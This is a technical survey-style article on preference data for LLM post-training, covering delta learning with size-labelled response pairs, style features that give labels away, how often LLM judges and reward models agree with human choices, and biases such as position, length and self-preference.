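One experiment kept Tülu 3's prompts and its fine-tuned 8B policy but replaced the preference data, whose labels had cost about $10,000. In the new data, Qwen2.5 3B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected ones. Training on these pairs raised the policy's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for Tülu 3's judge-labeled preference data. The trained policy also scored well above the 3B model whose responses it learned to prefer, which averages 57.5 on the same benchmarks.

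GPT-4o judged the same pairs and agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9, so reversing about a fifth of the labels to match a much stronger judge brought no overall improvement.

The choice of models mattered more. The average was 61.1 when Llama 3.2 3B wrote the chosen responses and the 1B model wrote the rejected ones, and 59.3 when Qwen2.5 1.5B was paired with 0.5B in the same way. Pairing Qwen2.5 72B with the 32B or 14B model left the policy worse than it was before training. In those two runs, the policy became less likely to produce both the chosen and the rejected responses. Geng and colleagues suggest that the policy learned to avoid good behaviour because the rejected responses were so much better than its own.

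To explain how two weak models can improve a stronger one, they analyse a simple classifier trained with labels from two others. Each classifier is a direction in space, and its ability is the cosine of its angle with the correct direction. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. Any error that both teachers share cancels, and the difference between them points partly towards the correct direction. The useful part of the signal is

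(ability of better teacher − ability of worse teacher) × (1 − ability of student²)

With abilities of 0.5 and 0.3 for the teachers and 0.8 for the student, this is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, which is positive even though both teachers are worse than the student. The student improves if this signal is larger than a second term, which measures how much the errors that the teachers don't share reinforce the student's own errors. Unrelated errors rarely line up in a space with many dimensions, so the second term is usually small.

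### Can style give the label away?

Two real language models also differ in habits unrelated to quality, such as how much bold text they use or how long their answers are, and these differences repeat on every prompt. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a policy trained on one fixed pair of models can learn these habits instead of what makes an answer good.

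Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. Someone who sees only whether each response has bullet points tries to guess which one is chosen. If exactly one has them, they pick that one, and otherwise they guess at random. Assuming the models write independently, there are four cases:

| Bullet points in | Chance | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
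| Chosen response only | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Both responses | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Neither response | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Rejected response only | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0 |

The guesses are right 75% of the time. If p_c and p_r are the rates at which the two models use the feature, the general formula is

accuracy = p_c(1 − p_r) + ½[p_c p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r)] = ½ + ½(p_c − p_r)

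If the smaller model uses the feature more often, the guesser simply picks the response without it. The best accuracy is therefore

accuracy = ½ + ½|p_c − p_r|

Collecting more prompts doesn't help, because the two rates stay the same. Averaging over the whole dataset can also hide the problem. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 90% of its mathematics answers and 10% of its coding answers, and the smaller model does the reverse. With equal numbers of mathematics and coding prompts, the overall rates are equal and the formula gives 50%. But within each subject, the presence or absence of bullet points identifies the chosen response 90% of the time, and the policy can easily tell the subjects apart.

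When a judge compares answers from many models, it sometimes chooses the answer from the model that uses more bullet points and sometimes rejects it, so differences in style tend to cancel out. They won't cancel completely if better models share a habit, such as writing longer answers.

### How large is the loss?

Curci and colleagues trained the fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B model on its original preference data, which came from many models and an LLM judge. Its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.80 percentage points. They then kept the prompts but took the responses from a single pair of models, always marking the larger model's response as preferred. Over five different pairs, the average change was −0.14 points, and the best pair raised the score by only 0.67.

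Six other policies, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did better with the judged data, gaining 0.5 to 3.8 points. When trained on pairs with Qwen3 4B's response preferred over Qwen3 0.6B's, three of the six ended up worse than before training.

The chosen response was the longer one in 82% of the Qwen3 4B and 0.6B pairs, compared with 55% of the judged pairs. Length can't explain everything, because responses from two pairs of OLMo 2 models were almost equal in length and still gave poor results. The researchers therefore trained a simple classifier on formatting features such as bold text, numbered lists and the marker before a final answer. On mathematics responses from two pairs of models, it ranked a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair and 100% for the other.

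During training, the policies also learned to tell chosen from rejected responses much more accurately with single-pair data than with judged data, but without matching gains on benchmarks. This is consistent with the policies learning style, but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't remove the style differences and retrain.

They tested whether more variety helps. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and drew the two responses from different tiers. They always chose the response from the higher tier, so they still needed no judge.

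| Policy | Average single pair | Nine models, no judge | Many models and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

For the first two policies, variety closed a little over a third of the gap to judged data. The rest of the gap may come from the judge or from differences between the models that wrote the responses.

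### Why delta learning succeeds in some tests

The results conflict even for closely related policies. Geng and colleagues trained OLMo 2 7B on responses from Qwen2.5 3B and 1.5B, which raised its average score from 50.0 to 55.0. Training on its original judged data gave 54.8. Curci and colleagues found almost no gain from training OLMo 2 1B on any of their pairs.

An independent test by Melikidze and colleagues supports Geng and colleagues. Pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B gave the Tülu 3 model its largest gain after DPO, an average of 13.7 points across four benchmarks. When Curci and colleagues used the same two models as generators, OLMo 2 1B gained 0.67 points. Part of this difference comes from AlpacaEval 2, which Curci and colleagues didn't use and on which the Tülu 3 model gained 31.6 points. But the Tülu 3 model also gained an average of 7.7 points on the other three benchmarks.

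Some of the rejected responses may have been too good for the smaller policy, OLMo 2 1B. Three of the five pairs made it worse, and all three used rejected responses from models stronger than the policy. In two of them, the rejected responses came from OLMo 2 1B Instruct, which solves 67% of GSM8K problems, while the policy solved 52%. The two Qwen2.5 pairings that hurt the Tülu 3 model were similar. The strength of the rejected responses can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen2 1.5B, which solves 53%, got its best single-pair result from one of the same pairs.

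The training settings may matter too. Curci and colleagues found that higher learning rates badly damaged policies trained on single-pair data, so they included much lower rates in their search. Very small updates may not change a policy enough to improve it. A developer can't yet predict from these studies whether delta learning will suit a particular policy, and would need to compare it with judged data in a trial run.

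Doing without labels also saves less money than it used to, since GPT-6 Luna could label Tülu 3's data for roughly $430. Delta learning still makes generation cheaper.

Size-labelled pairs have a clearer weakness when used to train a reward model. In Melikidze and colleagues' test, a reward model fitted to the Qwen3 pairs gained 0.100 on RewardBench 2, while one fitted to random judged pairs gained 0.278. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to a lack of variety in the responses. Curci and colleagues' formula suggests this happens because a reward model can fit the data by recognising which of the two Qwen models wrote a response, which does not help it compare two responses from another model.

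How well the pairs work may also depend on the training method. Melikidze and colleagues saw a large drop in performance when they replaced DPO with SimPO or with IPO, another method that learns directly from pairs. But Geng and colleagues report that delta learning also works with SimPO.

According to Curci and colleagues, the Olmo 3 team combined judged pairs with size-labelled ones and found that they complemented each other. The mixture makes sense if size-labelled pairs have a dependable quality gap and judged pairs from many models make style a less reliable clue.

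## How often do automatic labels match human choices?

When choosing the better of two chat responses, recent reward models and LLM judges usually agree with a person about 60% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement often rises above 80% when one response is clearly better or when researchers leave out ties. Even a perfect labeller would fall short of 100%, because people disagree with each other.

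### Raw agreement, ties and chance

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two labellers give the same label, and it depends heavily on how researchers count ties. Suppose a judge and a person each label the same 100 pairs as A, B or a tie. They pick the same winner on 53 pairs and opposite winners on 12. Both call a tie on 10 pairs, and only one of them does on the other 25.

| Rule for ties | Calculation | Agreement |
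|---|---|---|
| A tie is a label like any other | (53 + 10) / 100 | 63% |
| Half a point if only one calls a tie | (53 + 10 + 12.5) / 100 | 75.5% |
| Drop every pair with a tie | 53 / 65 | 82% |

*SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical search, uses the half-point rule. *MindTailor* (2026), which describes an emotional support system, reports agreement under the other two rules for three pairs of LLM judges. Dropping ties raised agreement within each pair from 66–76% to 82–91%.

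Dropping ties removes the pairs that the labellers found hardest to separate. A reward model will still label one response in such a pair as better, and agreement calculated without ties doesn't measure the quality of those labels.

Some agreement is due to luck. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each kept its overall share of A and B answers but assigned them at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both labellers choose the first response half the time, the expected agreement is 50%, so a raw agreement of 80% gives a κ of 0.6.

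In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge that decides whether a response breaks a written rule agreed with individual people on 86.7% of labels (κ = 0.71). People agreed with each other on 88.9% (κ = 0.76).

*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) points out that κ can be low despite high raw agreement when one model wins most comparisons. Suppose two labellers agree on 87% of pairs and each prefers model X to model Y 90% of the time. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so κ is only 0.28. If researchers shuffle the responses within each pair and record whether the first or the second one won, the agreement expected by chance is 50% and κ is 0.74. The choices are the same in both cases, so two values of κ are comparable only if the labels were recorded in the same way.

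Both measures are based only on the verdict. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *EnGRICH* that a judge choosing between two responses can often reach the right verdict even when its critique is unreliable.

### What human disagreement does to the figures

Suppose the standard is the majority view in a large population, and each person matches it on 80% of pairs, with independent errors. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If a labeller is right with probability a and a person with probability p, then

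agreement = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

If people are each right on 80% of pairs and their errors are independent, two people agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs, and a majority vote of three is right on 89.6%. The table gives the figures for automatic labellers of different accuracy, assuming that their errors are independent of people's errors.

| Accuracy of the labeller | Agreement with one person | Agreement with a majority of three |
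|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 74% |
| 85% | 71% | 78% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% |

A judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other still gets one pair in five wrong. A judge that is 85% accurate agrees with people 71% of the time, compared with 68% agreement between people, and still gets 15 pairs in 100 wrong. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that well-prompted judges match or exceed the level of agreement between people on subjective tasks. Judges can reach that level and still mislabel many pairs.

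Comparing a judge with a majority vote can also mislead, as the last column shows. A judge that is only as accurate as one person agrees with a majority of three on 74% of pairs, while two people agree with each other on 68%. The judge looks better than a person because the majority is wrong less often than any of its members. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports this kind of result and warns against comparing the two figures directly. A fairer test also compares each person with the majority of the others.

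Correlations can also mislead when a judge exaggerates the differences between models. In *EuroExec* (2026), a study of business decision tasks, DeepSeek v4-Pro's scores correlated with people's scores more strongly than people's scores did with each other. But the judge overrated the best models and underrated the worst, and according to the researchers, this wider spread produced the stronger correlation.

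The formula also works backwards, giving the accuracy of a labeller from its agreement with one person:

a = (agreement − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

A labeller that agrees with 70% of single human votes is 90% accurate if individual people match the majority view 75% of the time, but only 75% accurate if they match it 90% of the time. Agreement with single votes is therefore hard to interpret unless several people have labelled at least some of the same pairs.

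The assumption of independent errors rarely holds exactly. If a judge and the people share a weakness, such as a liking for confident answers, they'll agree on some wrong choices, and the formula will overstate the judge's accuracy. Also, some disagreements aren't errors. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a detailed answer and a short, direct one. Both may be correct, and different users may prefer different ones.

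### How closely do people agree?

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference is one of the largest open sets of human preference labels, with 40,476 comparisons. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people label each one on a six-step scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They report a weighted κ of 0.89, which looks near-perfect, but two features of the method make it higher than a simple count of matching choices would suggest.

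The weighting penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. If two people choose −3 and 3, the penalty is the maximum, 6² = 36. If they choose −1 and 1, it is 2² = 4, a ninth as much. In both cases the two people picked opposite responses, so for DPO their labels are simply opposite.

Wang and colleagues also cleaned the labels before measuring agreement. For each comparison, they kept the three labels closest to each other, and they dropped the comparison if those three still differed by more than 2 points. If five people answer −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, for example, only the last three labels stay, so a 3–2 split becomes a unanimous choice of the second response. This filtering probably makes the dataset better for training, but the resulting κ doesn't show how often two randomly chosen annotators would agree.

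Other studies show much lower agreement on difficult pairs. Cao and colleagues asked seven people to judge 23 pairs of responses, and any two of them chose the same winner 62.1% of the time on average. The researchers had picked 21 of the pairs because LLM judges disagreed about them, so agreement on ordinary pairs is probably higher.

### MT-Bench and AlpacaFarm

Two studies from 2023 did much to establish LLM judges as a substitute for human labellers. The MT-Bench study, by Zheng and colleagues, had six models, ranging from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answer 80 two-turn questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. Both GPT-4 and people, mostly graduate students, judged the answers. The researchers counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the two answers being compared.

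On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of votes when ties counted as a label, and on 85% without ties. Two people agreed with each other on 63% of votes with ties and 81% without. Without ties, judges also agreed with more than 80% of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer.

AlpacaFarm, by Dubois and colleagues, was a set of tools for testing training methods with simulated human feedback. To check the simulation, the researchers had four crowdworkers compare two responses to each of about 650 instructions. Their LLM evaluator matched the majority choice on 65% of pairs, about as often as a single crowdworker matched the majority of the other three (66%).

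AlpacaFarm's 65% and MT-Bench's 66% aren't directly comparable because AlpacaFarm uses two labels, while MT-Bench with ties uses three. Guessing would match human choices about 33% of the time with three equally common labels and 50% with two. Corrected for chance, agreement is roughly 0.49 for MT-Bench with ties and 0.30 for AlpacaFarm.

The larger gap, between 85% and 65%, probably has several causes. MT-Bench's 85% leaves out ties, while AlpacaFarm's workers also had to label close pairs. Some of MT-Bench's pairs set GPT-4 against a much weaker model, which makes the choice easy. The human labellers also differed. Under the simple model above, MT-Bench's 81% implies that each person matched the majority view on about 89% of pairs, while AlpacaFarm's 66% implies about 75%.

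In both studies, the judge did about as well as one person. But one person's labels were much less consistent in AlpacaFarm than in the other study, so two judges that are both "as good as a human" can have very different error rates.

### Benchmarks of preference and benchmarks of correctness

Researchers test automatic labellers on collections of responses with a known right choice. In some collections that is the response people chose, and in others it is the one that is factually correct, follows the instruction or passes a program's checks, regardless of what people would have preferred.

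Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) contains a human preference set and a correctness set. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built the human set from 16,038 votes by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena on responses from 20 strong models. They leave out ties when they measure accuracy. For each prompt in the correctness set, they sampled 32 responses from one model, checked them against answer keys or with programs, and paired correct responses with incorrect ones.

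RewardBench 2 tests correctness. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, chose this approach because human preferences are subjective. Most of its 1,865 prompts come from real users, and the labeller usually has to find the one right response among four. The method of deciding what is right varies:

- for precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, a program checks the response;
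- for mathematics, the researchers took a majority vote of sampled answers and then checked every example by hand;
- for factual accuracy, two language models judged each response, and the researchers kept the label only if both agreed.

The 475 factual prompts therefore rest partly on LLM judges themselves, although the researchers spot-checked the results.

| Test set | What decides the right choice | Score from guessing |
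|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preference | One visitor's vote | 50% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Average of the three closest human labels | 50% |
| PPE, correctness | An answer key or a program | 50% |
| JudgeBench | Objective correctness | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | Correctness, checked differently in each domain | 25% in most domains |

A score on RewardBench 2 isn't directly comparable with an agreement rate on pairs, because the right response has to beat three others rather than one. A labeller that picks the right response on 66% of prompts would be right on between 66% and 87% of the individual pairwise comparisons. The upper figure assumes the three comparisons are independent (0.87³ is about 0.66).

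The same labeller can do well on one kind of test and poorly on another. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected scores for many reward models and judges. The table gives some of these scores as percentages, including those on the first RewardBench, an older test in which the labeller chooses between two responses.

| Labeller | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE, human votes | PPE, correctness |
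|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (8B) | 90.4 | 66.5 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| INF-ORM (70B) | 95.1 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 64.7 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (0.6B) | 85.2 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 68.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B, Qwen3) | 93.7 | 78.2 | 70.6 | 75.1 |

INF-ORM scores more than 8 points higher than GPT-4o on RewardBench but matches fewer human votes. The smallest Skywork model has less than a hundredth of INF-ORM's parameters but matches slightly more votes. ArmoRM, the labeller in most of the sample-size experiments, matches only 60.6% of the votes.

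High RewardBench scores partly reflect flaws in the test. Wang and colleagues note that correct mathematics responses put the answer in a box while wrong ones put it after a heading, so a reward model can pick out the right response by its format. The human votes are more useful to a developer choosing a labeller for general chat.

### How well do current labellers match people?

In Frick and colleagues' 2024 tests, the best single judge, GPT-4o, matched 67.7% of the Arena votes, and the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, matched 66.6%. A group of judges matched 68.6%, less than a point more than GPT-4o alone. Prompt wording made a bigger difference for GPT-4o mini, a small judge, which matched 66.5% of the votes with one standard prompt and 62.8% with another.

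By 2025 the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model had raised the figure to 70.6%. Each pair has only one visitor's vote, so the data can't show how close this is to the highest possible agreement. If visitors match the majority view 80% of the time, a labeller that always matched the majority would agree with 80% of the votes, and the Skywork model's score would mean that it matches the majority about 84% of the time.

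*DualEval* (2026) reports similar accuracy for two reward models predicting the winners of human votes, again without ties. Over all 891 pairs, its proprietary reward model was right about 75% of the time and a public one about 62%. Developers who rely on public reward models can't assume those models will match the best proprietary results.

In the widest comparison of judges, Cao and colleagues tested 21 models, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on about 50,000 pairs from 17 public sources. On average, the judges matched the existing labels on 66.5% of held-out pairs. This figure only partly measures agreement with people, because some labels came from AI and others from tests of correctness. Among four judges with published individual results, average agreement with the labels ranged from 63.8% for Qwen3.5 4B to 70.8% for Qwen3.5 27B.

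Two judges in the same study chose the same winner 74.0% of the time over the full collection. Agreement between judges is therefore a poor substitute for agreement with people. Part of the reason, according to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), is that strong judges from different companies tend to make errors on the same pairs. On RewardBench, the errors of two such judges had an average correlation of 0.42, and six strong judges provided about as much independent evidence as two.

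In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a majority vote of eight untrained judges predicted human labels less well than one 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge that the researchers had trained on human preferences with DPO. The test used responses that contain advertising, and the possible labels were A, B or a tie.

Scores on correctness are rising faster than agreement with votes. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 judge's score on RewardBench 2 from 80.0% to 85.1%. They gave it a separate list of criteria for each prompt and used programs to check requirements such as length. The best reward model in Malik and colleagues' 2025 results scored 84.1%.

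### Two small checks from 2026

Developers sometimes check a labeller on their own data, but often with very few examples. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, August 2026) compared a reward model's labels with the choices of three people on each of 30 pairs. The reward model matched the majority choice 71.4% of the time.

No whole number of matches out of 30 gives 71.4%, so the calculation must have left some pairs out. Twenty matches out of 28 would give that figure, with a 95% confidence interval from about 53% to 85%, so the labeller could be barely better than chance or very good. Half the pairs also came from instructions that the pipeline had marked as needing improvement, so they may differ from the rest of the data.

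Weng and colleagues ran a larger comparison in May 2026, using a model's responses to 150 prompts before and after training. Four judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5 397B) evaluated each pair in both orders, and three non-expert annotators compared the same pairs. The table gives each group's majority verdict.

| Verdict | Four judges | Three people |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model better | 95 (63.3%) | 76 (50.7%) |
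| Tie | 35 (23.3%) | 61 (40.7%) |
| Original model better | 20 (13.3%) | 13 (8.7%) |

Among pairs with a clear winner, the trained model won 83% according to the judges and 85% according to the people. The two groups could still have disagreed about many individual pairs, and the researchers didn't publish a pair-by-pair agreement rate.

Given these totals, the two groups could have agreed on at most 76 wins, 35 ties and 13 losses, or 124 of the 150 pairs. They must therefore have disagreed on at least 26 pairs, or 17%. The judges picked a winner on at least 26 pairs that the people considered equal. A policy trained on those pairs would learn a preference that most of these annotators didn't have.

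### Domain

*DualEval* found clear differences between subjects.

| Subject | Pairs | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |

Both models matched people's choices most often on mathematics, probably because people and reward models both tend to reject responses with wrong answers. The mathematics figures come from only 120 pairs, so they are uncertain by about 6 to 8 points either way, but the gap between mathematics and generic prompts is larger.

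On PPE's tests of correctness, Claude 3.5 picked the correct response in 86% of mathematics pairs but only 54% of coding pairs, barely above chance. OffsetBias, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, reached 74% on the same coding test. A developer with prompts from several subjects might therefore do better using a different labeller for each one.

On RewardBench 2, following exact instructions is the hardest domain for most labellers. The best reward model in Malik and colleagues' table got 66.3% of those prompts right, compared with 96.7% for safety. Weng and colleagues' judge improved from 61.8% to 71.0% in this domain, partly because programs checked the requirements directly.

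Strong judges aren't better in every domain. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, they are more accurate than open-weight judges on RewardBench, but the advantage largely disappears on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of preference pairs about safety.

Agreement also depends on what the judge assesses. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) reports a test with 30 pairs in which a judge agreed with people more about whether a text followed its instructions than about its creative quality. But when the researchers swapped the order of the texts, the judge was more consistent about creative quality (83.3%) than about instructions (76.7%), so a judge's consistency doesn't show that it agrees with people.

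### Language and expertise

Human annotators in HelpSteer3-Preference agreed slightly less for languages other than English. The weighted κ was 0.857 for the multilingual part, compared with 0.894 to 0.897 for general, scientific and coding prompts. Language may not be the cause, because a different company recruited the multilingual annotators. They also chose "slightly better" more often, which suggests either that the paired responses were closer in quality or that the annotators were more cautious.

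An overall agreement rate can also hide differences between languages. PPE's human votes cover more than 121 languages, but 55% of the votes are on English prompts and only 338 are on Korean ones. A labeller could do badly in Korean without noticeably changing its overall rate. A separate rate for Korean would still be uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way.

The quality of human labels depends on who supplies them. For HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators needed a relevant degree to label scientific questions and software engineering experience to label code. In 2025, Wang and colleagues knew of no evidence on how well language models could replace these specialists as labellers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental coach, notes that agreement varies with the task and the expertise of the human raters.

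Experts and judges may also apply different standards. In the drug-discovery study, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the annotators disagreed seven times about whether an answer was complete, and the judge was stricter each time. The judge held answers to the exact wording of the criteria, while the annotators considered their practical use. High agreement with non-experts wouldn't show whether a judge gets such cases right.

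### How close the two responses are

Agreement depends heavily on how close the two options are in quality. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. *SABER-Math* found the same tendency for search results. A judge agreed with people on 78.0% of 200 pairs overall and on 86.3% of those with a wide gap in estimated relevance.

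Judges also disagree with each other. On 23% of pairs in Cao and colleagues' collection, at least a third of the judges who made a definite choice disagreed with the majority. Two judges agreed only 49.8% of the time on those pairs.

Benchmark pairs may be closer together than the pairs that developers train on. Frick and colleagues deliberately chose strong models, while an automatic pipeline usually takes the highest- and lowest-scoring of several responses. To estimate the difference, suppose that score and quality are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The labeller then puts two random responses in the right order with probability

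½ + arcsin(ρ) / π

where arcsin(ρ) is in radians. If the labeller is right on 70% of random pairs, ρ is about 0.59. With the same correlation, the highest-scoring of five responses is better than the lowest-scoring one about 86% of the time.

The selection therefore roughly halves the error rate, from 30% to about 14%, without any change to the labeller. The real improvement will be smaller if the selected responses score well because of the labeller's errors. To measure a training set's error rate, a developer has to check pairs from that set after selection and filtering, because the labeller's accuracy on a public benchmark can be higher or lower than its accuracy on the set.

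## Why do automatic labels depart from human choices?

A judge may choose differently from people because something irrelevant affects its verdict, such as the order of the responses, their length or their resemblance to its own writing. It may also fail to work out which response is correct. The strongest judges of spring 2026 picked the correct response in about 96% of pairs on one hard test, but they matched people's preferences only slightly more often than GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Disagreement among people explains part of the remaining gap.

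### Order of presentation

When a developer swaps two responses and asks the judge again, the verdict often changes. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested judges from four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The judges picked the response shown first 78% of the time, and 55.4% of verdicts reversed after a swap. Random wavering can't explain a rate this high. If a judge picks response X with probability q whatever the order, its two verdicts differ with probability

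2q(1 − q)

which never exceeds 50%.

Newer judges vary widely in how much response order affects their verdicts. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 of them in March and April 2026 and measured how far the first response's share of wins was from 50%. On MT-Bench, the difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. Swapping the order of the responses changed the median judge's verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the harder JudgeBench pairs.

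A judge's preference for one position can change with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 4.1 points from an even split between positions on MT-Bench. But *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that when its choice between two summaries changed with their order, it picked the second position in 794 of 908 cases and the first in one. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the second summary in that test, yet in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. A developer therefore can't correct for order by subtracting a fixed amount from one position's score.

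The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that close pairs are the most vulnerable to position bias, because the judge has little besides position to base its choice on. Long texts can also be difficult. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini chose the same position in both orders 78.7% of the time on pairs of long-form writing. On the advertising pairs in *LLMAdBench*, even the most consistent of eight judges failed the swap test 24% of the time.

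A judge's choice can depend on the order in which the answers appear. Part of this order effect comes from a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) switched off the heads most responsible in open-weight judges, which reduced the effect by 33% to 54%. Switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%.

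The usual remedy is to run both orders and average the results. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's tests of 50 open-weight judges on eight test sets, this raised average agreement with human labels from 57.7% to 62.5%. Averaging removes the advantage of a position but can't recover a preference that is missing from the judge's outputs. When a judge picks different winners in the two orders, the pair becomes a tie, so a developer using the judges that Awuni and colleagues tested would lose more than half the pairs. Losing them is partly useful, since many are probably close.

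Scoring responses separately avoids bias from the order of the responses, but the order of the possible scores in the rubric can still affect the result. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), rotating the scores through every position improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 tests and never reduced it. The judges that improved were strongly biased to begin with.

### Length, formatting and confident tone

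Language-model judges can prefer a long, polished answer to a better one. The adversarial part of LLMBar, a test set for judges, contains pairs in which the worse answer looks better. Mukherjee and Sitaram's 50 judges matched the human labels on 45.6% of these pairs, even after averaging over both orders of the answers. A rule that always picked the shorter answer would have matched 79.9%. On the easy part of LLMBar, the same judges reached a median of 89%.

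Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in their 21 judges. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, and they conclude that length matters much less than it did in 2023. They used only one prompt and caution against applying the result more widely. The correlations are also suspiciously low. Mukherjee and Sitaram could predict 62% of human choices on MT-Bench from length alone, so a judge that matches people should show some correlation with length, even without a bias of its own.

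Removing every effect of length would be a mistake, because people sometimes prefer the longer answer for containing more of what they need. LLM-jp-4's length filter drops pairs with very unequal lengths. This avoids having to decide whether the longer answer in those pairs is better, but it also discards some longer answers that are.

Telling the judge to ignore length and position helps a little. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this instruction with six judges on four test sets, and it raised agreement with people from 56.8% to 61.7%. Averaging the judge's results over both orders of the answers gave 60.0%. The researchers also found a direction in each judge's internal activations that tracks length. Removing it eliminated the length bias but did not make the judges agree with people more often.

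Formatting and tone can affect a verdict in the same way. Scoring each response separately reduces this effect but does not remove it. Tripathi and colleagues tested assertive, wordy and flattering rewrites, which swayed separate scores much less often than direct comparisons. Another option is to rewrite both responses in a neutral style before judging them, although the rewriting model may change the meaning.

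### The judge's own text

A judge may prefer its own answers because they're better, so a high rate of choosing them doesn't prove bias. One way to test for bias is to compare how different judges rate the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) does this for medical questions and reports that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the names of the models removed only about 8% of the bias.

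Awuni and colleagues applied the same idea to model families, with no judge evaluating its own answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support, compared with 54.4% from the other judges. For Yi, the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%. The advantage averaged 6.7 percentage points over the four families. If the researchers had compared only how each judge treated the different families, Qwen would have looked heavily biased and Yi unbiased, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

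Differences in judging skill could explain some of this. A judge that often guesses moves every family's score towards 50%, which helps a weak family like Yi, while a more discerning judge scores a strong family like Qwen higher. But skill can't explain why the Gemma judge gave Gemma's below-average answers 54.3%, compared with 45.9% from the other judges.

Familiarity is a more likely cause. The judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from their own model family. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this in a statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. Familiarity doesn't seem to explain everything, since *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports some self-preference even among answers that are similarly predictable to the judge.

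Other results suggest that judges' bias towards their own model families is smaller. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, reports no strong family pattern among frontier judges.

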